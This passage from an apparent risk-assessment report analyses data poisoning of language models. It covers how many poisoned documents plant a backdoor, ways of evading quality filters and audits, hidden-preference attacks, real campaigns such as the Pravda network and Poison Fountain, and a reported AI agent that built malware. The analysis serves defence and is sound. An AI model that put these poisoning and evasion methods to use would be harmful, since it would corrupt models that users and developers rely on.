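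The same law shows how dilution protects a model. Suppose a is 1.5 and a group has placed a fixed amount of garbled text in a training set. If the developer collects ten times as much clean text, the poison rate falls to a tenth and the damage falls by a factor of 10^1.5, or about 32. To do as much damage as before, the group would have to write ten times as much garbled text.

The researchers expected the exponent a to be 2. Training on clean data settles the model like a marble at the bottom of a bowl. A little poison pushes it sideways by a distance proportional to ε, and near the bottom of a smooth bowl, the height rises with the square of that distance. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, so this picture is too simple for language models. Halder and colleagues suspect that rare but informative examples are responsible. They show mathematically that such examples can produce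 fractional exponents, but only hypothesize that this explains the results in real language models.

The values of C and a also changed with model size and training length, so a single fitted curve can't reliably predict the damage to a frontier model. The poison rates were higher than in most backdoor research. At the tiny shares in the 250-document table, the general damage would probably be too small to notice.

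This result is consistent with the others. Training on ordinary text continually reinforces ordinary prediction, which counteracts the effect of garbled text. But ordinary text almost never contains the attacker's trigger, so training on it does little to weaken the model's learned response to that trigger.

### What an assessor should count

The amount of data belongs in a capability rating, but the right unit depends on what the attacker wants.

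| Attacker's aim | What to count | Largest relevant test |
|---|---|---|
| Plant a simple backdoor through web text | Poisoned documents: between 100 and 250 for gibberish | 13 billion parameters, 260 billion tokens |
| Plant a backdoor through fine-tuning data | Poisoned examples: from about 20 to about 1,000, depending on the behaviour and settings | GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose size is not public |
| Change the model's opinion of a company | Probably both, and the effect may not survive fine-tuning | 7 billion parameters, at a fixed share |
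| Make the whole model worse | Share of the training data | Small models, at high poison rates |

A training set of 15 trillion tokens is 58 times the size of the largest one in the 72-model study. In that study, the number of poisoned documents an attack needed stayed roughly constant while the training data grew more than 20-fold. This is a good reason to expect the number to stay fairly low in larger training sets, but Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

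There is even less evidence on harmful behaviours. In a single training run in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, 2,500 poisoned documents in 100 billion tokens left a backdoor that worked on only 1.4% of prompts. An assessor could reasonably assume that a few hundred documents would plant a backdoor that produces gibberish in a frontier base model, but not that they would plant a dangerous one in a finished assistant.

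For backdoors, though, a developer shouldn't lower the rating just because its training set has grown. If it collects twice as many web pages, the same few hundred poisoned documents make up half as large a share of the data, but the attacker has twice as many pages on which to plant them.

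## Do the attacker's knowledge and strategy still limit what is possible?

An attacker often has to understand a traffic system in detail and carefully calculate which data to change. Someone can attempt to poison a language model without doing either, by publishing ordinary prose on the web.

### What each attacker has to learn

Most of the traffic attacks that Wang and colleagues reviewed assume an attacker who knows everything about the target. To manipulate a traffic signal, the attacker may need to know its control algorithm, the algorithm's settings and how the city installed it. Other attacks require knowing how a sensor produces its readings, which radio protocols vehicles use, or how drivers respond to a false traffic jam. This knowledge also goes out of date as roads, equipment and traffic patterns change.

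An attacker can sometimes learn how a system works by experimenting. In one study that Wang and colleagues describe, the attacker queries a traffic signal system, works out its control logic from the responses, and plans the attack on an imitation of it.

The attacker in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* knows nothing about the target's architecture, its other training data, its tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) or its chat template (the hidden formatting that separates a user's messages from the model's replies). The finished model still had the backdoor. Graf and colleagues also assume an attacker who has never seen the developer's code, data or weights.

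Fendley and colleagues note that many papers on data poisoning assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure. This assumption is fairly new, and it means the success rates in those papers may not apply to an outsider who lacks that knowledge.

A web poisoner's main limitation is a lack of feedback. After planting a page, they may wait months for the next model, whereas someone who deceives a traffic signal can see the effect by watching the lights. If that model behaves normally, the attacker can't easily tell whether the crawler missed the page, a filter removed it, or the model didn't learn from it.

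### What a secret recipe protects

The developers of Dolma 3, FineWeb and DCLM publish their data sources and filtering tools. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep most of these details secret.

An attacker targeting an open dataset can run its filters on a page before choosing it. In the HalfLife estimates, an attacker who knew which pages would survive needed about 350 pages instead of 6,300. The attacker could also download the finished dataset and search it for their own text, which would show whether a single rule had removed their whole batch. *Anti-AI in the Wild* found a page from a crawler trap in FineWeb this way.

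Knowing the filters would help less if the developer changed them before the next crawl.

If the developer keeps its recipe secret, the attacker can't run these checks and has to post more pages or vary them more. But the main source of the data is still known, since OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledge using Common Crawl. An attacker can also guess that any developer wants readable pages and will remove spam. Keeping the architecture secret offers even less protection against plain-prose poisoning, because the attacker doesn't need to know the architecture.

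Secrecy also prevents outside researchers from measuring how much planted text survives a frontier company's filters.

### When the attacker needs a model

Knowledge matters more if the attacker wants to hide the purpose of the attack from anyone who reads the training data. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught models a secret response to a secret prompt without including either in the training text. Both were random tokens, so the behaviour was harmless. The researchers wanted dataset owners to be able to show that a company had trained on their data.

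Training on a piece of text moves a model's weights in a particular direction. Bouaziz and colleagues calculated the direction in which the secret itself would move the weights, then searched for other text that would move them the same way. They measured the match as

similarity = cos(g_secret, g_poison)

Here g_secret is the direction for the secret and g_poison is the direction for the planted text. Their similarity is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. An algorithm altered the planted text in small steps to increase the similarity. The directions depend on the weights, so the attacker needs a trained model that resembles the target.

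The team tested models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters. In one test, poison made up about 0.003% of the training tokens. When given the secret prompt, the smallest model had the correct tokens among its 20 most likely guesses 20% of the time, the middle one 80% and the largest 100%, compared with about 0.04% by chance. Further training on a billion clean tokens didn't change these results.

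Appearing among the top 20 guesses is good evidence that a company used the dataset, but it is a weaker effect than a backdoor that reliably produces a chosen response.

The number of poisoned tokens again mattered more than their share of the training text. In a test with one secret, doubling the text while keeping the same amount of poison left the success rate at 25%, and quadrupling the text lowered it only to 20%.

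In the 2025 version of their paper, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the target's architecture and tokenizer. In the conference version (2026), they tried the attack on a model with a different tokenizer, and the correct tokens were still among the top 20 guesses 59% of the time. The planted text also worked on models of other sizes, but better when the attacker's model was larger than the target. An outsider attacking a frontier model would almost certainly have a smaller model than the target.

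The experiments took about 2,000 chip-hours in total, or roughly ten days on a machine with eight AI chips. A university laboratory could afford this, but it is much more demanding than posting comments.

An ordinary filter would also remove the planted text in its current form. The text consisted largely of disconnected words, and a standard quality classifier rated every sample as low quality. Bouaziz and colleagues did not try to disguise it and leave that to future work. Their method hides what the attacker wants, but they found it less effective than putting the secret directly into the training data.

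### Small changes and plain prose

Wang and colleagues describe an attacker who looks for the most damaging change that is still too small to notice. This makes sense when the attacker alters an existing record. If a car is travelling at 50 km/h, a false reading of 52 is a small change and 150 is a large one.

Image researchers can measure changes in a similar way. *SAGE* (2026), which tests a defence for image classifiers, describes limits of 8 and 16 as common, apparently on the usual 0-to-255 scale for pixel brightness.

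In *Infusion*, Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026) calculated barely visible changes to 100 of 45,000 training images to make a classifier mislabel a chosen picture. The attacker's label became more probable in all 2,000 trials. It was the classifier's top prediction in 37% of them, up from 10% before the attack.

The method was much less reliable on text. The experiments with language models were preliminary, and the changes worked best when they strengthened something the model had already learned. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) adds that the effects fade with longer training. The attacker also needs a model similar to the target, a sample of its training data, and the ability to edit whichever documents the calculation selects, most of which would belong to other people on the web.

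The size of a change to text is hard to define. Changing "safe" to "unsafe" in a kettle review adds only two letters but reverses its meaning, while a rewrite can replace nearly every word and keep the meaning. A newly written page has no original to measure a change against.

To escape notice, a new page has to look like other people's pages. The limit in Wang and colleagues' formula, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, could then become something like

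s(x) ≥ τ for every planted page x

where s(x) is the score that a quality filter gives the page and τ is the lowest score it accepts. Fluent prose can pass this test even when it is absurd. In one of Graf and colleagues' simulations, a page with a comment claiming that gravity doesn't exist in Australia scored about 300 times the minimum.

The pages also have to differ, or the developer might remove them together as near-duplicates. This used to require many writers, but a language model can now produce thousands of pages on different subjects and in different styles. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, prose of this kind worked better than imitation conversations and had fewer features that filters could detect.

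Graf and colleagues' results are less clear. In their largest base model, planted text laid out as a conversation shifted opinions by 19.0 percentage points, compared with 18.2 for the same kind of text without labels. After fine-tuning, the conversation text still shifted opinions by 2.6 points, while the unlabelled text no longer had an effect. But in their two smallest models, the unlabelled text had the larger effect after fine-tuning. The format may therefore affect how much of the effect survives later training, but the attacker doesn't need a sophisticated algorithm to choose one.

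An attacker who supplies fine-tuning data can hide their purpose even in readable text. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a model to favour a subject, such as the United Kingdom, while writing short answers to unrelated requests. They then removed the answers that referred to the subject or showed detectable approval of it. Other models trained on the remaining answers still developed the preference.

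Earlier research had found a similar effect, called subliminal learning, but it largely disappeared when the two models came from different families, so an attacker would have needed to know which model the victim was training. *Phantom Transfer* worked across several families, so the attacker doesn't need to know this. It also survived all 11 data-level defences that the researchers tested, including a filter that was given a full description of the attack.

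This attack depended on the share of poisoned examples. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned answers and 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. The attack is therefore more plausible for a contractor who supplies much of a dataset than for an outsider who runs a website.

### Languages and subjects with little text

An attacker can also choose a target that few other people write about. Graf and colleagues suggest that languages with little online text may be easier to saturate with poison, although they didn't test this.

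Suppose a kettle maker plants 2,000 pages in a language that has 200,000 pages in a crawl, so the planted pages are 1% of the pages in that language. The same number of pages in English would be about 0.0003% of the English pages in Common Crawl's December 2025 release, if 28% of that release is in English, as in the sample from *Anti-AI in the Wild*.

A larger share of the data does little for a simple backdoor, but it helps an attacker who wants to make a model worse at the whole language, and probably one who wants to change its opinions. The developer's choices also matter. The Olmo 3 filters remove pages in other languages, but a company that wants its model to work in a small language can't filter that language out and may have few other sources.

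An obscure subject in English offers a similar opportunity. If only 30 pages discuss a new kettle, a rival could easily publish 300 more.

### Scoring knowledge and skill

The car industry's points show roughly how much these requirements separate one attack from another. The table leaves out elapsed time and access, which depends on how the attacker gets data into the pipeline.

| Attack | Knowledge | Expertise | Equipment | Total |
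|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims in plain prose | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A backdoor in plain prose | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| A hidden preference in fine-tuning data | 3 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| Calculated text for an open model | 0 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Calculated edits to existing pages for a secret model | 7 | 6 | 4 | 17 |

An assessor has good reason to rate the calculated attacks as less likely. They require specialist skills and a suitable model, and so far they have produced either weak effects on language models or text that is easy to filter. Unlike the other attacks, the hidden preference requires the attacker to know what kind of fine-tuning data the company wants. But these ratings could soon be out of date, because both *Winter Soldier* and *Phantom Transfer* reduced what an attacker needs to know.

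The two attacks that use plain prose have nearly the same scores. Even if access and time added ten points to each, both would still have high feasibility. An assessor who relied on knowledge and strategy would therefore have to rank them by impact alone, unless there was evidence that people were more likely to try one than the other.

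## Who has tried to poison AI training data, and what does the record show?

Propagandists, artists and activists have all tried to put misleading material where AI companies will collect it. But as of early December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly confirmed that an attacker poisoned the training data of a deployed frontier model. Recent news was about laboratory demonstrations such as *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, in which researchers planted the backdoor themselves.

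Lakera, a security company, describes what may be the closest thing to a real case. It reports that in 2025, hidden instructions in code on GitHub, a software-sharing site, poisoned a DeepSeek model that someone had fine-tuned on that code. The report is unconfirmed and doesn't seem to involve the model that DeepSeek offers to the public.

Nobody seems to count poisoning attempts, although an assessor would need that number to rate likelihood. The security company Vectra AI writes in *Data poisoning* that none of the analyst reports and surveys it checked gives a figure for how often poisoning happens.

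### Training on a false page and reading one

News reports often confuse poisoned training data with false pages that a chatbot reads while answering. Many chatbots answer questions by searching the web and basing the answer on the pages they find, which researchers call retrieval. A false page can produce a false answer this way without changing the model's weights.

The Schneier on Security blog post *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a technology journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page about the best hot-dog eaters among technology journalists. The journalist made up a championship and put their own name first in the ranking. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating the claim. No company collects data, trains a model and releases it in a day, so the chatbots almost certainly found the page through a search, not in their training data as the post's title implies.

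The two problems need different defences. Blocking a site stops a chatbot from reading it and improves the answers at once, but it does not correct a false claim the model learned in training. For that, the developer has to train the model further or retrain it from scratch.

An outsider can sometimes tell whether a false claim in a model's answer came from its training data or from a web search. If the claim first appeared after the training data ends, it can't have come from training. Asking the same question with web search turned off is another useful test.

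### The Pravda network

Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites, published 3.6 million articles in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day, according to *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025). Sadeghi and Blachez, who work for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, argue that the network writes for AI models rather than human readers. They quote John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, who told a conference of Russian officials that "we can actually change worldwide AI."

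NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots and reported that they repeated the Pravda network's false claims 33% of the time. Sadeghi and Blachez wrote that the network was infiltrating the data that chatbots retrieve. The news site Meduza (2025) reported the same finding as evidence that Pravda's articles had entered the chatbots' training data.

*LLMs grooming or data voids*, a study by other researchers, found a much lower figure. It tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok in April 2025 with 13 questions, asking each one four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. Most of the answers with these links warned that the claim was unverified or came from a disinformation campaign, and four used the link to support the claim.

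The researchers criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions, for using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and for counting as errors some answers that identified a claim as disinformation. They attribute the remaining errors to data voids, subjects that reliable sources barely cover. As evidence, they note that all 34 links appeared in answers to NewsGuard's questions or to very specific ones that closely matched Pravda stories. Three questions about false claims that the mainstream press had widely debunked produced no links.

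The reply makes a convincing case that an ordinary user would rarely meet these claims, although 13 questions is a small sample and the researchers call their study preliminary. It is a weaker argument against manipulation, because a data void explains why a chatbot relied on a Pravda page but not why somebody wrote the page. A propagandist would also have good reason to fill subjects that nobody else covers. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, notes earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be targeting data voids in this way.

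Neither study shows that any company trained a model on Pravda articles, because all the chatbots in the second study could search the web and NewsGuard's claim was about retrieval.

### Propaganda in Common Crawl

The Digital Forensic Research Lab at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, looked at training data more directly. Its *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that Common Crawl held 37 articles from the network in November 2024 and about 40,000 English ones a year later. About 2,200 of those would reach the training set if a developer's filters kept 5.5% of them, as the Olmo 3 filters did in the HalfLife analysis, and none would if the developer blocked the network's sites.

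DFRLab concludes that training data "has already been compromised", but its test can't show this for Pravda. The researchers gave Meta's large base model Llama 3.1 405B the opening sentence of an article and checked whether the model could continue it word for word. The model's training data ends in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed, so DFRLab had to test other material.

| Material | In Common Crawl | Could the model reproduce it? |
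|---|---|---|
| An article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, about alleged US biological laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 copies from 2023 | Almost word for word |
| A press release from a Chinese state broadcaster about a documentary on the Iraq War | Yes | Almost word for word |
| A fake news site run by Doppelgänger, a Russian influence operation | Nearly 10,000 pages | No |
| Ordinary articles from Glassbridge, a network of pro-Chinese sites | Pages without their text, which loads separately | No |

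The RT result is good evidence that Meta trained on the article or a copy of it, but not that a chatbot built on the model would repeat the claim to someone who asked about Ukraine. RT also had millions of human readers, so it may not have written the article to influence AI.

The Doppelgänger result is harder to interpret. Meta's filters may have removed the pages, but a model can learn from a page without memorising it. Thousands of different articles making the same point could shift a model's answers even if it couldn't reproduce any of them.

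Pravda content can also reach training data indirectly, through Wikipedia. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* reports that Wikipedia contributors have steadily cited Pravda sites as sources. A developer that blocked the sites would still collect the Wikipedia articles that cite them.

### Artists who alter their own pictures

Nightshade is a free program for artists who don't want companies to train image generators on their work. It changes a picture of a dog, for example, so that people still see a dog but a model trained on the picture learns the features of a cat. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that the program generates a picture of a cat, then adjusts the dog picture so that a model represents the two similarly. The program limits how much the pixels can change so that the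 alteration is hard to see.

A generator trained on enough of these pictures starts to draw the wrong thing when asked for a dog. The damage can spread to related words such as "wolf" and "puppy". In laboratory tests, fewer than 100 altered pictures could corrupt what Stable Diffusion XL, a popular image generator, drew for one prompt.

Many people have at least considered using Nightshade. *Anti-AI in the Wild*, by Zhang and colleagues, cites 250,000 downloads in the five days after the program's release. The University of Cambridge puts total downloads of Nightshade and Glaze, a related program that disguises an artist's style, at almost nine million. Download counts don't show how many altered pictures are online, or whether any company trained on enough of them to notice an effect.

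Developers can also undo the changes. The University of Cambridge describes LightShed, a method that detects and removes them. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that ordinary image-editing models can strip many kinds of protection when given a simple text instruction. But a company has to decide to clean its pictures, and cleaning billions of them costs money.

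Nightshade is real data poisoning, and it works only through training data. But its users mostly want companies not to train on their work, and they pose no threat to a company that doesn't. The number of Nightshade users is therefore weak evidence of how many people would plant a backdoor in a language model.

### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain, which came to public attention in January 2026, has a more hostile aim. Its website says "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", according to Futurism, a technology news site. The organisers regard AI as a threat to humanity and think regulation can't stop it. An anonymous member told The Register, another news site, that the people involved work for major US AI companies.

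The project runs a service that produces faulty code and false text. Website owners can set up their sites to send this material to AI crawlers while human visitors see the normal pages. The service generates new text and code for every request, so a developer can't remove the material by looking for duplicates.

Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 of its responses in August 2026 and checked 322 by hand. They found false facts, broken logic or misused software functions in 68%. A public filter for code kept 93.6% of the faulty programs, compared with 95.0% of ordinary programs from GitHub. Among filters for text, C4's kept 50.8% of the false text, FineWeb's kept 13.0% and DCLM's kept 0.1%. These filters mostly rejected the text because it was laid out like technical documentation, not because of its errors, and they rejected genuine documentation too.

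Very little of this material is known to have reached a public archive. Common Crawl stored 14 documents from the project's own address in the first half of 2026. The project is meant to make whole models worse, which depends on the share of training data that is poisoned. Fourteen documents among billions would have no visible effect.

The true number is probably higher, but it is hard to say by how much. Website owners who use the service have good reason not to disclose it, and there is no repeated text to search for. Zhang and colleagues found one site run by someone outside the project, and Common Crawl had no record of it. AI companies don't publish what their own crawlers collect.

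The movement appears small, judging by online discussion. Zhang and colleagues searched 931,640 Reddit posts from communities that discuss AI and found 3,312 about some action against it, of which only 151 involved data poisoning. In the project's own Reddit community, its developer wrote more than half of the posts whose author is known. But one person was enough to run the service, and others have built on it. A program called Slopinator packages the faulty code as software projects and uploads them to GitHub, where AI developers collect code for training.

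### Malicious files on model hubs

Criminals upload harmful models to public hubs, but the known cases involve malware rather than poisoned training data. For *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, with 2,428 downloads in total. In the main campaign, the attacker hid a program for controlling Windows computers at the end of the model files, and later changed the chat template so that the model would print the command for unpacking the program.

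heise online's *Hugging Face* describes an earlier case with much the same aim, in which model files opened a connection through which an attacker could control the user's computer. In all of these attacks, the harm came from code packed with the model, and the attacker didn't need to influence its training.

Five in 3.3 million is a very low rate, but it doesn't measure how many models contain a backdoor. A scan for hidden programs and altered templates can't detect learned behaviour, which exists only in the model's weights.

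Researchers have shown that such uploads are feasible. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* mentions PoisonGPT, a demonstration in which researchers uploaded a model that gave false information but looked just like the genuine one. According to TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026), the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear poisoned an openly available model in about an hour for less than $100. In *Trained to betray* (2026), Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warn that poisoned datasets and models could make coding agents run an attacker's programs.

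### What the cases imply about frequency

People publish false articles, altered pictures and faulty code every day, and some say openly that they want AI models to learn from this material. For attacks like these, an assessor can put the chance of an attempt close to 100%, so the likelihood of a successful attack depends almost entirely on the chance that an attempt works.

The public cases include no confirmed attempt to plant a secret backdoor in a frontier model. This could mean that nobody has tried or that any attempts went unnoticed. Frontier models already have huge numbers of users, so a lack of targets can't explain the absence of confirmed attempts, although it largely does so for connected traffic signals.

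### Why a clean record says little

Suppose auditors examine n frontier models for backdoors and find none. Let p be the share of such models that contain a backdoor, and let d be the chance that an audit finds a backdoor that is there. Each audit then has a p × d chance of finding something, and the chance that all n find nothing is

(1 − p × d)^n

The largest p that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%. Solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

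p_max = (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / d

With 30 models and a d of 10%, 0.05^(1/30) is about 0.905 and the bound is 0.095 / 0.1, so 30 clean audits would rule out only values above about 95%.

| Models audited, none found poisoned | Audits find every backdoor | Audits find half | Audits find one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 52% | No limit |
| 30 | 9.5% | 19% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 9.9% |

A bound of 95% means that the audits couldn't have ruled out a backdoor being present in most models, not that most models probably contain one. Other evidence, such as the difficulty of getting a harmful backdoor through post-training, suggests that the true share is far lower.

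Running more audits would lower the bound only slowly. With a d of 10%, it would take about 3,000 clean audits to reach a bound of 1%, and far fewer than 3,000 frontier models exist. Doubling d would halve the bound, so improving the audits is a more realistic way to lower it.

The calculation also assumes that the audits are independent, but companies train on much of the same web text and may test for backdoors in similar ways. If one audit misses a particular backdoor, the next will probably miss it too, so 30 audits could provide only as much evidence as a few independent ones.

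### How often would an audit find a backdoor?

The 10% is an assumption, and the real figure depends on the backdoor and the audit. A backdoored model usually passes ordinary tests, according to AISLE, a security company that works on detecting such models. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the largest model, with 0.1% of its pretraining data poisoned, ran the attacker's command on about 92% of prompts containing the trigger but behaved normally on inputs without it.

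A carelessly made backdoor is easier to find because it sometimes appears without its trigger. If a model misbehaves on 2% of ordinary requests, the chance that an auditor sees it at least once in 150 requests is

1 − 0.98^150 ≈ 95%

If the model misbehaves only 0.1% of the time, the same test has a 14% chance of catching it. When Pallakonda and colleagues fine-tuned models to leak passwords, most of those trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones leaked them no more than 2% of the time. A test of this size might catch some of those models, but it could easily miss one made by a more careful attacker.

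Whether an audit finds a backdoor also depends on the trigger. An auditor could find a backdoor that activates in a certain year by changing the date in the prompt, but would be very unlikely to guess a trigger like the name of a made-up village. Attackers can choose triggers that the usual audits miss, so a method that finds half of the backdoors in a laboratory might find a much smaller share of real ones.

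Checking the training data instead of the model has similar problems. Zhang and colleagues ran the data from three published poisoning attacks through standard filters, which kept poisoned and clean examples at rates that differed by at most 6.4 percentage points. They also used six language models to look for errors in Poison Fountain's output. The models' agreement with human checkers ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

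### Who would want to, and how that could change

Most people who want to misuse AI now have easier options than poisoning its training data. A propagandist or a dishonest company can get a false page into chatbots' answers within a day through retrieval. A thief can hide malware in a model file and see the results as soon as someone opens it. Poisoning a frontier model takes months and may fail without the attacker ever knowing why. The easier options are a plausible reason for the lack of confirmed cases, and a more reassuring one than the possibility that poisoning has gone undetected.

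But attackers have more to gain from poisoning as people use models for more things. A thief could gain much more from a backdoor in an agent that runs commands on its user's computer than from one in a chatbot that only writes text. Better defences against other attacks could also make poisoning more attractive. If chatbots stopped relying on unknown websites, for example, propagandists would have more reason to target the training data.

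The most extreme motive is political power. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which its publisher, Forethought, calls a rough research note, describes an attacker who gives advanced AI systems a secret loyalty and later uses them to seize power. Today's models may not be capable enough for this to be worthwhile, so a lack of past attempts is weak evidence about future ones. The attacker would also have to plant the data before the powerful model existed.

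*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a sharp increase in hacking with AI agents since September 2026. The agents are faster, cheaper and more persistent than human hackers, but they exploit weaknesses that were already known. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC similarly expects AI to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile groups without fundamentally changing their goals.

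ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes an agent that used the model hub Hugging Face to publish a fake model containing a program for stealing passwords and keys. The agent tested the program on its own machine and posted its own keys online. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the repositories involved the same day, and investigators found no sign of a real victim.

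The NCSC's warning is about hacking, and it doesn't show that data poisoning is increasing. But AI probably makes poisoning less work too, and according to DFRLab the Pravda network already uses AI tools to produce its articles. These tools help most with attacks that need many pages, such as slanting a model's answers on a topic. They help less with a simple backdoor, since one person could write 250 documents by hand.

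## How much harm could a poisoned model do?

Impact, the other half of the risk score, depends on how many people an attack reaches and how badly it harms each one. Wang and colleagues' scale for traffic attacks runs from a single road user to a whole network.

An attack can do much more harm if its effects spread. In Feng and colleagues' tests, false vehicles raised the average delay at one junction by up to 23%. Roads & Bridges' *Vulnerability analysis and defense framework for the cybersecurity of a traffic control* describes an attack on one critical location that raised delay across an entire road network by about 200%. The delay spread because queues on the main road stopped cars from turning out of a side street.

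### From one driver to a whole network

Language models have a rough equivalent for each level of the transport scale.

| Transport | Language model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One road user | One person or organisation | A backdoor with a trigger that only one company's files contain |
| A stretch of road | One product, or one subject in every product | False warnings to anyone who asks about a certain kettle |
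| A whole network | Every product built on the same base model | A backdoor with a trigger that turns up in ordinary work everywhere |

If a developer uses the same poisoned base model in a chatbot, a coding agent and a customer service tool, all three contain the backdoor from the first day. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, calls this correlated exposure. A single trigger could affect every agent that shares the flaw, although companies usually assume that their systems will fail at different times.

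A backdoor does no harm until someone meets the trigger, however. A simple estimate of the daily harm is

daily harm = N × m × s × h

where

- N is how many times a day people use the model;
- m is the share of those uses in which the trigger appears;
- s is the chance that the model then does what the attacker wants;
- h is the harm done each time.

Suppose people use a model 100 million times a day, the trigger appears in one use in a million, and the backdoor works half the time when triggered. That makes 50 incidents a day. A company with that many users would hardly be hurt by 50 unreadable answers, but it would be by the theft of 50 sets of passwords. Poisoning experiments mostly measure how often the backdoor works when triggered, so an assessor has to find the number of uses, the frequency of the trigger and the harm per incident elsewhere.

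### Nonsense and bias

The gibberish backdoor, which 250 documents can plant in a base model, is the mildest harm researchers have tested. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* measured its effect as a rise in perplexity, which doesn't show how much harm it does. Users can see that a gibberish answer is useless and ask again. The harm would be greater if the trigger were the name of a company that relied on the model to answer its customers.

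Biased recommendations are harder to notice, because a shopper who gets a false warning about a kettle has no reason to doubt it. Zhang et al. and Graf et al. both scored bias by comparing the probabilities of two prepared answers. In Graf et al.'s largest fine-tuned model, the highest poison rate raised the score by less than three percentage points.

Three points are difficult to convert into an estimate of lost sales because the test counts a slight preference for the attacker's answer the same as an overwhelming one. A real chatbot might also write neither of the prepared answers and recommend a third brand.

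### From a false answer to a bad decision

In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tested whether a model that gives a false answer also causes bad decisions. They further trained eight models, with 0.5 billion to 48 billion parameters, on text that named the wrong capital for certain countries, with 1,000 false statements for each. For comparison, they trained copies of the models on the same text with the correct capitals.

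When the researchers compared the two capitals directly, the poisoned models favoured the false one between 95.8% and 100% of the time. The researchers then used the models in a guessing game. A simple program had to pick a country's capital from eight cities using only a model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital was one of four named cities. With the poisoned models, the program picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with the correctly trained copies.

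The game allows one wrong answer in seven, which explains part of the gap. But the gap already appears in answers to single questions. When a question separated the true capital from the false one, the smallest model gave the answer that fit the false one only 42% of the time, compared with 27% to 29% for models trained on the truth.

The direct test can also understate the damage. Gemma-2-9B's share of correct picks fell by 26.4 percentage points, but its picks of the false capital rose by only 10.3 points. The rest of the drop came from picks of other wrong cities, which a researcher who counted only the attacker's answer would miss. In a test with fewer false statements, the smallest model still favoured the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, but those cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the pick changed from the true capital to the false one.

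Tian and Rizoiu also trained a model on misleading Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts reported more than 180 arrests for arson, but police had charged only 24 people over fires they suspected were deliberately lit. Of the trained model's 36 answers about the fires, 15 included claims of arson arrests, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Thirteen of those 15 answered prompts that didn't mention arson. A civil servant who asked for a briefing on the fires could therefore pass on the false story without having asked about arson.

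These results show that an assessor can't measure s by asking the model a direct question. But the models learned the false claims through extra training on data where those claims were concentrated, so the results don't show how often the same claims would have an effect if they were scattered through trillions of tokens.

### Medical errors

False medical information can injure people, which makes its impact medium or high under the NIST definitions. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, replaced part of The Pile, a popular public training dataset, with false medical text. Models trained on the altered dataset were more likely to make medical errors, even when the false text made up 0.001% of the tokens.

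TechSpot reports that the researchers chose 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, and had GPT-3.5 write convincing but false articles. In the first tests, they replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant text in one of the three fields with these articles. The models then produced more harmful content about that field and about medical subjects the false articles didn't cover. Additional instruction training did not fix the problem.

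The researchers then tested a smaller amount of misinformation. Tangermann quotes their result in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation*. In a model trained on 100 billion tokens, replacing one million tokens with 2,000 false articles about vaccines, which cost $5 to generate, increased harmful content by 4.8%. Taken literally, that is about five extra harmful answers for every 100 harmful answers a clean model would have given. The effect is small for one patient, but it could be large across a model's millions of users.

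The researchers estimated that a similar attack on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 would need 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. Llama 2 trained on 20 times as much text, and the estimate uses 20 times as many articles, so it assumes that the attack needs a fixed share of the data. If the number of articles mattered more than their share, the attack would be cheaper.

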